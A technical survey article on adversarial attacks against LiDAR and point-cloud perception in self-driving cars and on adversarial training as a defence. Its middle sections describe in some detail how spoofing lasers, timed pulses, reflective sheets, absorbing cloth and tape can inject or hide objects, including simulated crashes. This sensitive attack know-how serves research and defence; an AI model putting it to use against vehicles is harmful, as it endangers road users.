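# Adversarial robustness training for LiDAR and point-cloud perception

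## LiDAR point clouds, attacks on them and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness training for LiDAR and point-cloud perception trains a neural network on deliberately altered 3D data so that it still recognises objects when an attacker later alters its input. The input is a point cloud, an unordered set of 3D points measured by a laser scanner or sampled from a digital shape. Self-driving vehicles use such networks to find nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Since 2018, researchers have shown that moving points a short distance, deleting some or adding others can make these networks miss or mislabel objects. Most early experiments used isolated computer-drawn shapes, such as chairs and bottles, which differ a good deal from street scans.

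### From laser pulses to points

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out a short pulse of infrared laser light and times the reflection. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the basic relation:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\tau$$

Here R is the distance to the target, c the speed of light and τ the light's round-trip time. A reflection from a car 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. Most automotive sensors register an echo when the signal from the light detector crosses a voltage threshold, which light from other sources can also cause. Guo notes that pulsed sensors, the most popular kind, are susceptible to sunlight and to interference from other devices.

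The delay gives only a distance. The direction comes from where the sensor was aiming: Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, describe a scanning system that steers each beam to a known horizontal angle φ and vertical angle θ. Trigonometry then gives the coordinates:

$$x = R\cos\theta\cos\varphi,\qquad y = R\cos\theta\sin\varphi,\qquad z = R\sin\theta$$

Spinning sensors turn a column of lasers through a full circle. The Velodyne HDL-64E, for example, draws 64 scan lines around the vehicle. Solid-state designs have no turning head. Some sweep the beam across a limited field of view with a MEMS mirror, a tiny tilting mirror on a chip. Flash sensors have no moving parts. A diffuser spreads one pulse over the whole scene, and a grid of photodiodes times the reflections from every direction at once. (Guo counts MEMS mirrors as solid-state, while *Which LiDAR scanning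 pattern is better for roadside perception* (2025) classes them as "hybrid solid-state".) All these pulsed designs use the same timing principle, but their points fall in different places. A conventional spinning sensor repeats the same lines at every turn, whereas some newer sensors trace a different path each time and gather points most densely in the middle of the view.

ModelNet40, the dataset on which much of this research began, has none of this structure. It contains 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes of man-made objects. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each model and rescale the cloud to a standard size. The cloud for a chair, for example, covers its back and underside as well as its front, with no floor beneath it and no measurement noise.

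A LiDAR records only the surfaces in its line of sight, and its points thin out with distance. Two beams 0.4 degrees apart land 7 centimetres apart on a wall at 10 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 50 metres. The returning light weakens with the square of the distance, as Li and Ibanez-Guzman show, so a dark surface far away may return nothing. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, add that nearby objects hide others and that weather and reflective surfaces corrupt the readings. The Waymo driving dataset has a separate difficulty level for objects with one to five points. An attack that changes 100 of 1,024 points has no obvious counterpart on such an object.

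### How networks process points

Image networks rely on a fixed grid of pixels. A point cloud has no grid, and listing its points in another order describes the same object, so a network has to give the same answer for every ordering. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, achieved this with a simple design. A small network h, identical for all points, turns each point's coordinates into K numbers, called features. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each of the K positions, and a second network γ turns those maxima into class scores:

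$$f(X) = \gamma\Big(\max_{x_i \in X} h(x_i)\Big)$$

In this basic form, PointNet processes each point independently until the pooling step. At most K points supply the maxima, and Qi and colleagues proved that these critical points determine the output. Deleting other points doesn't change it, and neither does adding points whose features don't exceed any existing maximum. This explains why PointNet copes well with random gaps and noise, but it also gives an attacker a short list of points to target.

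PointNet's weakness is that it has little information about local shape. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, therefore linked each point to its k nearest neighbours. Their network, DGCNN, computes a feature for every link from the point's own position and the offset to its neighbour, then keeps the maximum over the neighbours:

$$x_i' = \max_{j \in N(i)} h(x_i,\; x_j - x_i)$$

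After each layer, DGCNN recomputes each point's nearest neighbours using the points' features instead of their positions. Two wing tips of an airplane can therefore become neighbours in a deep layer although they are far apart in space.

The Point Cloud Transformer (*PCT*; Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) adapts the attention mechanism of language models to let every point affect every other. Each point gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. For each point, PCT computes a weighted sum of all the points' values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match that point's query. It then computes the point's new feature from the difference between its old feature and this sum, which the developers found more accurate than using the sum alone. PCT also groups nearby points at the start, because a single point's coordinates carry little meaning.

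These three networks classify single objects. A driving system needs a detector, which takes a whole scan and outputs a box for each object, with a position, size, heading and class. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) divides detectors into two groups. Point-based detectors, such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD, compute features directly on the raw points. Voxel-based detectors, such as VoxelNet and SECOND, first divide space into small cells called voxels and compute one feature per occupied voxel, often the average of the points inside. PointPillars, a widely used variant, replaces the voxels with vertical columns, or pillars, so the remaining layers can work on a flat map seen from above.

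Averaging the points in a voxel gives them all the same gradient, so a gradient-based attack pushes them in the same direction. The push can also move a point into the next voxel, where that gradient is no longer valid.

### Shifting, removing and adding points

The usual digital attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's weights. The attacker can then compute how the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, changes with the coordinates of every point. This gradient gives the direction to move each point to increase L fastest.

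**Point shifting** moves existing points within an attack budget ε:

$$x_i' = x_i + \delta_i, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The size of the perturbation budget ε means little without its units. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) scale each object into a cube running from −1 to 1 and let every coordinate change by up to 0.05. If a 4.5-metre car spanned that cube, 0.05 would be about 11 centimetres. Zhang, Hou and Yuan work on street scans and use budgets of 0.5 to 10 centimetres of straight-line movement per point.

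Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, were the first to study such attacks at length, in work published in 2019. Instead of fixing a budget, they searched for the smallest change that would make PointNet choose a particular wrong class t:

$$\min_{x'} \; \max\!\Big(0,\; \max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big) + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

Z_i is the network's score for class i, so the first term falls to zero once t has the top score. D measures how far the altered cloud x′ lies from the original x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Xiang and colleagues took 250 test objects from the ten largest classes of ModelNet40 and tried to make the network classify each object as each of the other nine classes. Shifting points succeeded every time. However, the altered clouds rarely fooled other networks. DGCNN misclassified only 1.9% of them, even when any wrong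 class counted as a success.

**Point addition** leaves the original points alone and puts new ones, Z, beside them, so that the network receives X ∪ Z. The new points could go anywhere, which makes the search enormous. Xiang and colleagues cut it down with a method they call initialise-and-shift. They place copies on top of existing points, preferably critical ones, and then let the optimisation above move only the copies. Those that barely move do not alter the shape, and the attacker can discard them. Because the two clouds now differ in size, D has to compare sets. The Hausdorff distance takes each new point's squared distance to the nearest original point and reports the largest, while the Chamfer measure reports the average:

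$$D_H = \max_{z \in Z}\, \min_{x \in X} \lVert z - x \rVert^2, \qquad D_C = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\, \min_{x \in X} \lVert z - x \rVert^2$$

Both versions of the attack succeeded in every attempt, adding an average of 88 points under the Hausdorff distance and 51 under the Chamfer measure. The Chamfer attack left more obvious stray points because that measure averages distances, so a few large ones have little effect. When Xiang and colleagues allowed only one compact cluster of new points, the success rate fell to 78.8%.

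**Point removal** deletes a subset R, leaving X \ R. Deletion is all or nothing, so it has no gradient to follow. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, got round this by observing that a point at the centre of an object says almost nothing about its shape. Sliding a point to the centre should therefore have nearly the same effect as deleting it, and sliding does have a gradient. They checked the idea on thousands of pairs of clouds, with 100 points deleted in one and moved to the centre in the other, and PointNet gave the same answer for more than 95% of the pairs. If r_i is the distance of point i from the centre, its saliency score is

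$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2}$$

A high score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss sharply. The score's exponent is adjustable and was set to 2 in their experiments. The attack deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores and repeats. Removing 200 of 1,024 points this way reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% when the same number were removed at random. DGCNN's accuracy after the attack was 64.2%. Some of the thinned clouds also looked like a different object to people. A street scan has no single centre, and Zhang, Hou and Yuan score each point only by the length of its gradient, $s_i = \lVert \partial L / \partial p_i \rVert_2$.

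All three attacks edit a list of coordinates after the sensor has produced it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that how to add scattered points in the real world was "still a question". Two other kinds of attack begin outside the vehicle. In spoofing, the attacker sends laser light into the LiDAR so that it reports false points or loses real ones. An adversarial object is a physical item whose shape or placement the attacker has optimised, such as one put on a car's roof to make detectors miss the car. In both cases the attacker controls the points only indirectly, through light or physical objects, so the sensor's geometry and timing rule out many of the changes that a digital attack can make.

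### From the first defences to adversarial training

One of the first defences tried to detect altered inputs without changing the network. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) observed that an adversarial cloud tends to sit in a narrow region of inputs that the network misclassifies, so small random changes affect the output more than they would for a natural cloud. They randomly changed each input many times and rejected it if PointNet's output varied too much. This caught more than 75% of their adversarial examples. But a vehicle that rejects a scan still has to decide what is in front of it. Other defences cleaned the cloud before classification by removing outliers or keeping a random sample of points. Sun and colleagues point out that several of these only hid the true gradient from the attacker and failed against adaptive attacks, which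 an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

Adversarial training changes the network itself. It came from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on examples x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after the worst allowed change to each example:

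$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The set S contains every change the attacker may make. For point shifting, these are all displacements within the budget ε. The attack performs the inner maximization, and training performs the outer minimization.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the common version each step is

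$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result falls outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it back in.

This example uses invented numbers to show one step of an attack on a single point. The point's original position is (0.40, −0.20, 0.10), the budget is 0.05 per coordinate and the step size is 0.02. After a few steps, the attack has moved the point to (0.44, −0.22, 0.10), where the gradient of the loss is (3.0, −0.5, 0.1). The signs of the gradient are plus, minus and plus, so the next step moves the point to (0.46, −0.24, 0.12). The first coordinate is now 0.06 from its original value, which exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to 0.45. The other two are within the budget, so the step ends at (0.45, −0.24,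 0.12). In a real attack, every other point in the cloud moves at the same time.

If 0.05 limited straight-line distance, as in the study by Zhang, Hou and Yuan, the same point would still be too far out, because its displacement of (0.05, −0.04, 0.02) has a length of 0.067. The projection would shrink the displacement by about a quarter, to (0.037, −0.030, 0.015). Two papers that both report ε = 0.05 may therefore have tested attacks of different strength.

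For each batch of examples, adversarial training starts from a random perturbation within the budget, runs several PGD steps against the current weights, and then updates the weights on the altered clouds. Sun and colleagues use seven steps in training, so each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of the one that ordinary training needs. For testing, they use 200 smaller steps.

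How well robustness to PGD carries over to other attacks depends on how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random positions around individual images and found that the final losses were similar, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They could not rule out isolated positions with a much higher loss, and they tested only small images. The objective also covers only the changes in S. A network trained on shifted points has not been trained on missing ones, and training is misdirected if S contains only changes that no real attacker could use.

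### Datasets and scores

Research on classifiers relies mostly on the first two datasets below, and research on driving detectors on the other three.

| Dataset | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | Points sampled from CAD models, 40 classes | 9,843 training and 2,468 test objects |
| ScanObjectNN | Objects cut out of scans of real indoor scenes | 15 classes |
| KITTI | Street scans from one 64-line spinning LiDAR, with labels only in the camera's field of view | 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans |
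| nuScenes | Drives in Boston and Singapore with one 32-beam spinning LiDAR, cameras and radar | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds |
| Waymo | Drives with one long-range and four short-range LiDARs | 798 training, 202 validation and 150 test sequences |

ScanObjectNN is the more realistic of the two classification sets because its clouds come from a real scanner. However, it contains indoor objects at close range, which are very different from a cyclist at 60 metres.

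The main scores for classifiers are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the network labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the same share under attack. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack with a particular budget. It is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attacker with that budget, because a stronger attack can only lower it.

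The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object enough or, in nuScenes, if its centre is close enough to the object's centre. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall for one class, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Because detectors differ in accuracy even without an attack, Zhang, Hou and Yuan compare them by the mAP ratio, which is the mAP under attack divided by the mAP on clean scans.

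Two detectors can have the same ratio even if one finds more objects under attack, as when one falls from 80 to 40 and the other from 60 to 30. A high ratio can also come from a badly aimed attack. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan ran PGD against SECOND with a budget of 7 centimetres, the attack slightly improved detection, giving a ratio of 103%. They thought that sorting the moved points into voxels again had probably broken up the attack's pattern. When they reversed the direction of every shift, the ratio dropped to 86%.

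## What an attacker can change in a real LiDAR scan

A roadside attacker can change only the light that reaches a LiDAR, which then computes its points in the usual way. The changes such an attacker can cause are called feasible perturbations, and a small budget ε for moving each point describes them poorly. The attacker can't move a point sideways by a centimetre, but may be able to move it 30 metres further away.

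### Points stay on their beams

Because a LiDAR takes each point's direction from its own aim, an attacker who delays, blocks or imitates an echo changes only the distance. If u_i is the unit vector along beam i and R_i the true distance, the point moves like this:

$$x_i = R_i\,u_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad x_i' = (R_i + \rho_i)\,u_i$$

The attacker sets one number per point, ρ_i, instead of the three set in digital point shifting. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues built this rule into their measurement-based model of laser attacks in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024.

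The rule also holds for mirrors, although they redirect the light. Suppose a beam hits a mirror 10 metres away, continues 6 metres to a wall at the side and returns by the same path. The delay corresponds to 16 metres, so the sensor places a point 16 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create such ghost points.

The common classifier budget of ε = 0.05, about 11 centimetres per coordinate on a 4.5-metre car, allows shifts that break the rule. A point that uses the full budget in all three coordinates moves 19 centimetres. At 20 metres, a sideways shift of 11 centimetres changes the point's direction by 0.32 degrees. On a sensor that fires every 0.2 degrees, this takes the point past the neighbouring beam, usually to a direction in which the sensor never fired.

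An attacker could in principle shift a point 11 centimetres along the beam by changing the timing by 0.75 nanoseconds. That shift is well above the sensor's own error, which Velodyne's data sheet lists as typically ±3 centimetres for the VLP-16, a 16-line spinning LiDAR common in security research. The same ε is only about 4 centimetres on a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, close to the sensor's error, and 30 centimetres on a 12-metre bus. Rescaling every object to one size therefore makes the attack weak on small objects and strong on large ones, although the sensor's error doesn't depend on the object's size.

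### Solid objects block the view

A pulse that hits an opaque surface goes no further. Some sensors can report two echoes from one pulse, for example when the beam clips the edge of a sign, but a car door still hides the road behind it. Adding a point to a real scan therefore usually means replacing the point the same beam would otherwise have produced. The digital version, X ∪ Z, keeps both points. If a fake car is added 5 metres ahead this way and the road behind it remains fully visible, the scan is physically inconsistent, and several defences check for this inconsistency.

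Deleting a car's points leaves a hole in the scan instead of revealing the road behind the car, because no light reached that road. The hole can also mislead a detector, since real objects leave holes behind them too. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes an attack called Shadow Hack, which uses reflective sheets to remove the ground's echoes and create an artificial shadow. In physical tests reported in *Invisible but Detected*, the sheets removed nearly all the points on them at distances of 1 to 14 metres, and the attack fooled PointPillars in up to 100% of cases at 10 metres.

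### Distant objects have few points to attack

The number of points on a flat surface facing the sensor follows from the angles between beams. For a surface of width W and height H at distance R, with angular steps Δφ and Δθ in radians,

$$N \approx \frac{W}{R\,\Delta\varphi}\cdot\frac{H}{R\,\Delta\theta} = \frac{WH}{R^2\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\theta}$$

In this example, a LiDAR sensor scans the rear of a car, which is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, in steps of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically.

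| Distance | Gap between columns | Gap between rows | Points on the car's rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7 cm | 14 cm | about 280 |
| 60 m | 21 cm | 42 cm | about 30 |

Tripling the distance to a car divides the number of LiDAR points on its rear by nine. The rear would have 1,024 points, the size of a typical ModelNet40 cloud, only at about 10 metres. An attack that deletes 200 points, a common setting in classifier experiments, would leave 80 at 20 metres, and at 60 metres the rear would have fewer than 200 points in total. The attack budget therefore has to shrink with distance or be set as a share of the object's points.

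An attacker also needs to change less when an object returns few points. *LiDAttack* (2024) placed a specially shaped object beside a target to make detectors misidentify the target, and the attack succeeded less often at close range. The study attributes this to the nearer target returning more points, which made its features easier to recognise. In real scans, dark or slanted surfaces randomly fail to return some echoes, so the formula gives an upper estimate for many cars.

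### Timing decides where a fake point appears

A spoofing device has to send its pulse while the receiver is listening. On the VLP-16 that window lasts about 667 nanoseconds, which corresponds to a range of 100 metres. Within the window, a longer delay moves the fake point further away.

The delay of an attacker's pulse also determines which beam the false point appears on. The VLP-16 fires its 16 lasers one after another, 2.3 microseconds apart, and repeats the cycle every 55.3 microseconds as it turns. A pulse that arrives one slot later falls on another scan line, and one that arrives a full cycle later falls on the next horizontal position. An attacker who knows this sequence can choose both the beam and the distance, which is called synchronised spoofing. The attacker's equipment detects the sensor's pulses, determines which laser is firing, and times its own light relative to upcoming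 pulses. The oldest method sent each received pulse back, and because that reply was always late, it could never produce a point closer than the attacker's own device.

The attacker's position also limits which points they can change, because the receiver accepts light well only while it faces roughly towards them. A single device therefore affects one sector of the scan. Estimates of the sector's width and of the number of points an attacker can control within it have grown greatly since 2019.

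### The 2019 attack on Baidu Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to connect spoofing measurements to a driving system's neural network. They attacked a VLP-16 indoors and tested the effect on the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Earlier researchers had produced at most 10 fake points, all in a single horizontal line. Cao and colleagues produced about 100 from more than 10 metres away, spread across all 16 scan lines and 8 degrees horizontally. Only about 60 of them, near the centre, appeared reliably.

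Sending these points without further planning never made Apollo report an obstacle. The group replayed recorded attacks, inserted them at 100 different angles and tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. A real car 7 metres away spans about 15 degrees and returns far more points than these attacks did.

They then searched for patterns that the network would mistake for a car. Instead of moving each point freely, they took a recorded pattern and allowed three changes to it as a whole, namely a rotation θ around the sensor, a shift τ in distance and a stretch s_h in height:

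$$(x, y, z) \mapsto (x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta + \tau,\;\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta,\;\; s_h z)$$

This is far more restrictive than PGD on every coordinate, although the stretch can still place points between the scan lines. Apollo's network divides the ground into a grid of cells and computes two scores for each. Objectness is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and positiveness is the confidence in the detection. The attack minimises

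$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{\text{cells}} \big(1 - \text{positiveness}\times\text{objectness}\big)\,M$$

where M is a weight that is highest at the place where the attacker wants the fake obstacle. Gradient steps alone often got stuck, because the loss was bumpy at small scales and almost flat at large ones. Starting from a grid of different rotations and shifts helped a good deal.

The test used 300 scans from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California, which Baidu recorded with a 64-line sensor. Cao and colleagues added the indoor fake points to these scans by computer and tried to make an obstacle appear 2 to 8 metres ahead. They succeeded in about 75% of cases with 60 fake points, the strongest setting and the one behind the figure in the abstract. The average success rate across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points was 43.3%, compared with 18.9% without the grid of starting positions.

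The group inserted each successful 60-point pattern into the following 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, and it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. When they replaced the fake points with new recordings from the spoofing device and applied the same transformation, the success rate was 90%.

Part of the weakness came from how Apollo's software processed the scan, not from the network's weights. In one attack, 20 fake points led Apollo to report an obstacle of 283 points, because the software had flattened the scan onto its grid and grouped real road points with the fake ones. Cao and colleagues suggested filtering out ground points first and retraining the network on their attacks.

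Two simulations then tested how the fake obstacle affected driving decisions. In the first, it made a moving vehicle brake from 43 km/h to zero within one second. In the second, it kept a vehicle stopped at a red light from moving after the light turned green. The simulator replayed recorded data and moved the vehicle exactly as planned. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 1.2 g, more than most cars can manage, so the result is evidence that the vehicle would decide to brake hard, but not that it would stop that quickly.

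The evidence has other gaps, some of which Cao and colleagues acknowledged. They assumed full knowledge of the network, and they didn't aim a laser at a moving car. They also added the points by computer, which left the real echoes behind the fake vehicle in place and so broke the occlusion rule. Still, the study showed that the number of points an attacker could then inject was enough to fool one network when an optimiser chose their position. A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported 200 stable fake points on the same sensor, and later work usually assumed that number.

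### How injected light removes real points

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that hiding a real object is generally the more dangerous attack because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. An attacker can make points vanish by adding light. A sensor that keeps only one echo per pulse discards the genuine echo if it registers the attacker's light instead, which leaves the real surface without a point. What happens to the fake point depends on the timing of the attacker's light.

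In a synchronised attack, the fake echo arrives almost immediately, so the point appears very close to the sensor. Very short delays are hard to measure, so most LiDARs delete points closer than a minimum distance, including this one. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used this method to remove every point of a pedestrian who was crossing in front of a stationary vehicle.

Sato and colleagues found a method that needs no synchronisation. Their high-frequency removal (HFR) attack sends pulses faster than the LiDAR fires its own, so one arrives in almost every listening window, at a random moment. Each affected point jumps to a random distance along its beam. They model the result as

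$$x_i' = \begin{cases}\xi\,u_i & \text{with probability } p_j\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \xi \sim U\!\left(0,\ \frac{c}{2f}\right)$$

Here f is the frequency of the attack pulses and U is a uniform distribution. The probability p_j depends on the horizontal direction j. On the VLP-16, it was almost 100% in the middle of the attacked sector and fell towards the edges. The sensor discards points that land too near or too far, and the rest form scattered noise where the car's outline used to be.

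Sato and colleagues suggest that software could recognise this salt-and-pepper pattern, which rarely occurs naturally, but recognising the attack would not restore the missing car to the scan. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the attacked point cloud as nearly random noise, without enough structure to recover the scene.

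Some removal attacks use no laser. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) covered objects with a black cloth that absorbs over 95% of the infrared light, and almost no points remained on the covered areas. Other attacks use electromagnetic interference. According to the research abstract in Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), this can disturb a LiDAR's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam steering, even if the device has passed strict compatibility tests. An attack on the beam steering would be an exception to the ray rule, because the sensor could then record the wrong beam direction.

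### Newer sensors overturned the assumptions of 2019

Nearly all the early evidence came from the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues measured three older-generation and six newer LiDARs and found that results from the VLP-16 generalized poorly to the others.

Attackers can do much more to the VLP-16 than previously assumed. With more careful optics and timing, the group injected over 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, and daylight and distances of up to 10 metres made little difference. A nearby car takes up about 2,000 points and 15 degrees, so an attacker can inject a complete fake car. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes another laser attack, PLA-LiDAR, that also injects thousands of points with the intended shape and position.

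Adversarial training can help only when the fake points differ from those of a real car. The 2019 attack worked because the network classified 60 unusual points as a car, and better training might correct that error. If the fake points match those of a real car, "car" is the correct classification from the points alone. Only other evidence, such as the scene behind the object, earlier scans or another sensor, can reveal the fake.

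Even on the VLP-16, the placement isn't exact. Sato and colleagues measured an error of about 10 centimetres for individual points within a scan, and a further error of about 35 centimetres that moves the whole pattern nearer or further between scans. Their model of an injected point is

$$x_i' = x_i + \big(\delta_i^{\,rand} + \delta_i^{\,inner} + \delta^{\,inter}\big)\,u_i$$

δ^inner differs for every point, δ^inter is the same for all points in a scan, and δ^rand is the extra error if the sensor varies its firing times. A digital attack with ε = 0.05 on a car relies on exact shifts of up to 11 centimetres. Random errors of 10 centimetres would blur most of such a pattern, but coarser patterns can survive. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) fooled a vehicle with pieces of cardboard. It still worked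 with each piece 10 centimetres out of place, but its success fell at 30 centimetres, which is more than the width of a grid cell.

Synchronisation failed on the newer sensors. Five of the six vary the time between pulses (timing randomisation), so an attacker can't predict the next pulse. The sixth, Hesai's XT32, appears to use pulse fingerprinting, which means sending two pulses for each measurement and rejecting echoes without the right gap between them. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

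The table gives results for the seven sensors on which the group measured both injection and removal attacks. Injection was synchronised on the two older sensors, the VLP-16 and VLP-32c, and random on the others. All removal attacks used HFR.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | Fake points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | One laser at a time, predictable | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
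| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

Although the counts are large, the attacker could place a chosen pattern on only one of these seven sensors, the VLP-16. This was impossible even on the VLP-32c, from the same manufacturer, because a fake pulse always hit two beams together and gave both points the same distance. That finding casts doubt on Cao and colleagues' expectation that their results would carry over to the 64-line model because of its similar design. The low figure for the OS1-32 is weak evidence about randomisation, since the group had no laser that matched the sensor's unusual wavelength.

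Sato and colleagues then used their models to test five detectors. They took one street scene from KITTI, placed a fake car at 15 distances from 0 to 14 metres and counted any overlapping detection as a success. With VLP-16 accuracy, the fake car fooled the KITTI-trained detectors in 80 to 100% of cases. With the timing randomisation of the newer sensors, the average fell to between 16 and 34%, depending on the detector. The simulation may somewhat overstate this drop, because its random errors are twice as large as the group's listed firing intervals imply under the usual formula R = cτ/2. For the Helios, it used a standard deviation of 1.5 metres instead of 0.75 metres.

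The training data mattered more than the design of the detector. PointPillars networks trained on five datasets gave very different results against the same randomised attacks:

| Training data | Average success of fake cars under randomisation |
|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% |
| Lyft | 90% |
| KITTI | 30% |
| Waymo | 16% |
| Apollo | 10% |

The networks trained on nuScenes and Lyft detected a car even when only 10 randomly chosen points of it remained. This makes it easy for an attacker to inject a fake car but hard to hide a real one. The Waymo and Apollo networks resisted injection better but missed real cars more easily when points were removed. Adversarial training against fake points alone could therefore make removal attacks more effective, so any evaluation should include both injection and removal.

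Fingerprinting had the opposite strengths to randomisation, working much better against removal than against injection. It limited the attacker to about 100 random points. That cut injection success by only 3% on average, since detectors recognise a car from fewer points, but deleting so few points leaves most of the car in view.

In a physical test, HFR hid five parked or stopped vehicles from Apollo's PointPillars detector in all 100 scans over more than 10 seconds. In a simulation of a complete driving system, Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the removal began at least 18 metres before the car, Apollo crashed in all 10 trials with the VLP-16, and also with the Helios despite its timing randomisation. It never crashed with the XT32, although the attack had sometimes fooled the detector in single scans, probably because object tracking retained the car when the detector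 missed it.

In later work on moving vehicles, Sato's group overcame that protection by using partial knowledge of a fingerprinting sensor's pulses, and removed more than 96% of the points in the attacked sector. More complex fingerprints are possible, but they shorten the sensor's range. Eye-safety rules cap the total light, so splitting each measurement into N pulses leaves each with 1/N of the power and cuts the range to roughly 1/√N of its original value, or about half with four pulses.

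### Tape on the sensor, and rain

An attacker who can touch the vehicle can also stick a specific tape over the LiDAR or camera. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this perspective-shift attack, which Calipari and colleagues from Munich presented at the USENIX VehicleSec symposium in August 2026. Both sensors are accessible from outside the car, and few owners check them for tape.

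Unlike spoofing, such an attack would make the sensor assign a correct distance to the wrong direction, if the tape bends the beams as its name suggests. A bend of one degree would displace an object by 17 centimetres at 10 metres and by 87 centimetres at 50 metres. The reported points would still lie on the sensor's nominal beams, but the whole scene would shift or warp. A per-point budget of 11 centimetres covers this displacement only at close range. It also allows every point to move independently, which a smooth optical layer can't do. Training on small rotations and warps of the whole cloud would match the attack more closely.

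Rain complicates every optical attack, but it can also help the attacker. A genuine echo comes from light that crosses the rain twice, while a spoofer's light crosses it once. If rain removes 20% of the light over 50 metres, the echo from a car at that distance loses 36% and the beam from a spoofer beside the car loses 20%, so the spoofed signal becomes stronger relative to the real echo. However, raindrops also scatter the beam, make aiming harder and add their own points to the scan. Water on a mirror or sheet changes how it reflects light. *Seeing is Deceiving* tested its mirrors only in clear, dry weather, so its success rates don't apply to rain or fog.

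### The argument for unconstrained perturbations

Real scans are messier than the ray model. Range noise affects every point, while vibration, calibration errors and the vehicle's motion during a sweep shift points sideways. Rain, snow, exhaust fumes and crosstalk (interference between nearby LiDARs) add points where there is no solid surface. One could therefore argue that a network should withstand any small change, whether or not an attacker could cause it.

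The history of the attacks also supports assuming a large attack budget, because the number of points an attacker could control on the VLP-16 rose from 10 in 2017 to 60 in 2019, 200 in 2020 and more than 6,000 in 2023. A defence designed for the 2019 attacks would have been out of date within a few years. *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, adds that lasers, specially shaped objects and ordinary objects in chosen places can all produce the same false points. Training tailored too closely to one of these methods may miss the others.

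But random noise usually changes the loss much less than an optimised attack does. To a first approximation, small range changes ρ_i alter the loss by the sum of each ρ_i times the gradient along its beam. An attacker can choose the changes so that all the terms add up, whereas in random noise they mostly cancel. For n independent changes of the same total size, the typical effect of noise is about 1/√n of the attacker's, or about 1/17 for a car with 280 points. Noise and weather are good reasons to train on random noise and simulated rain, but they are weak evidence that a network will ever receive the precise sideways pattern that PGD finds.

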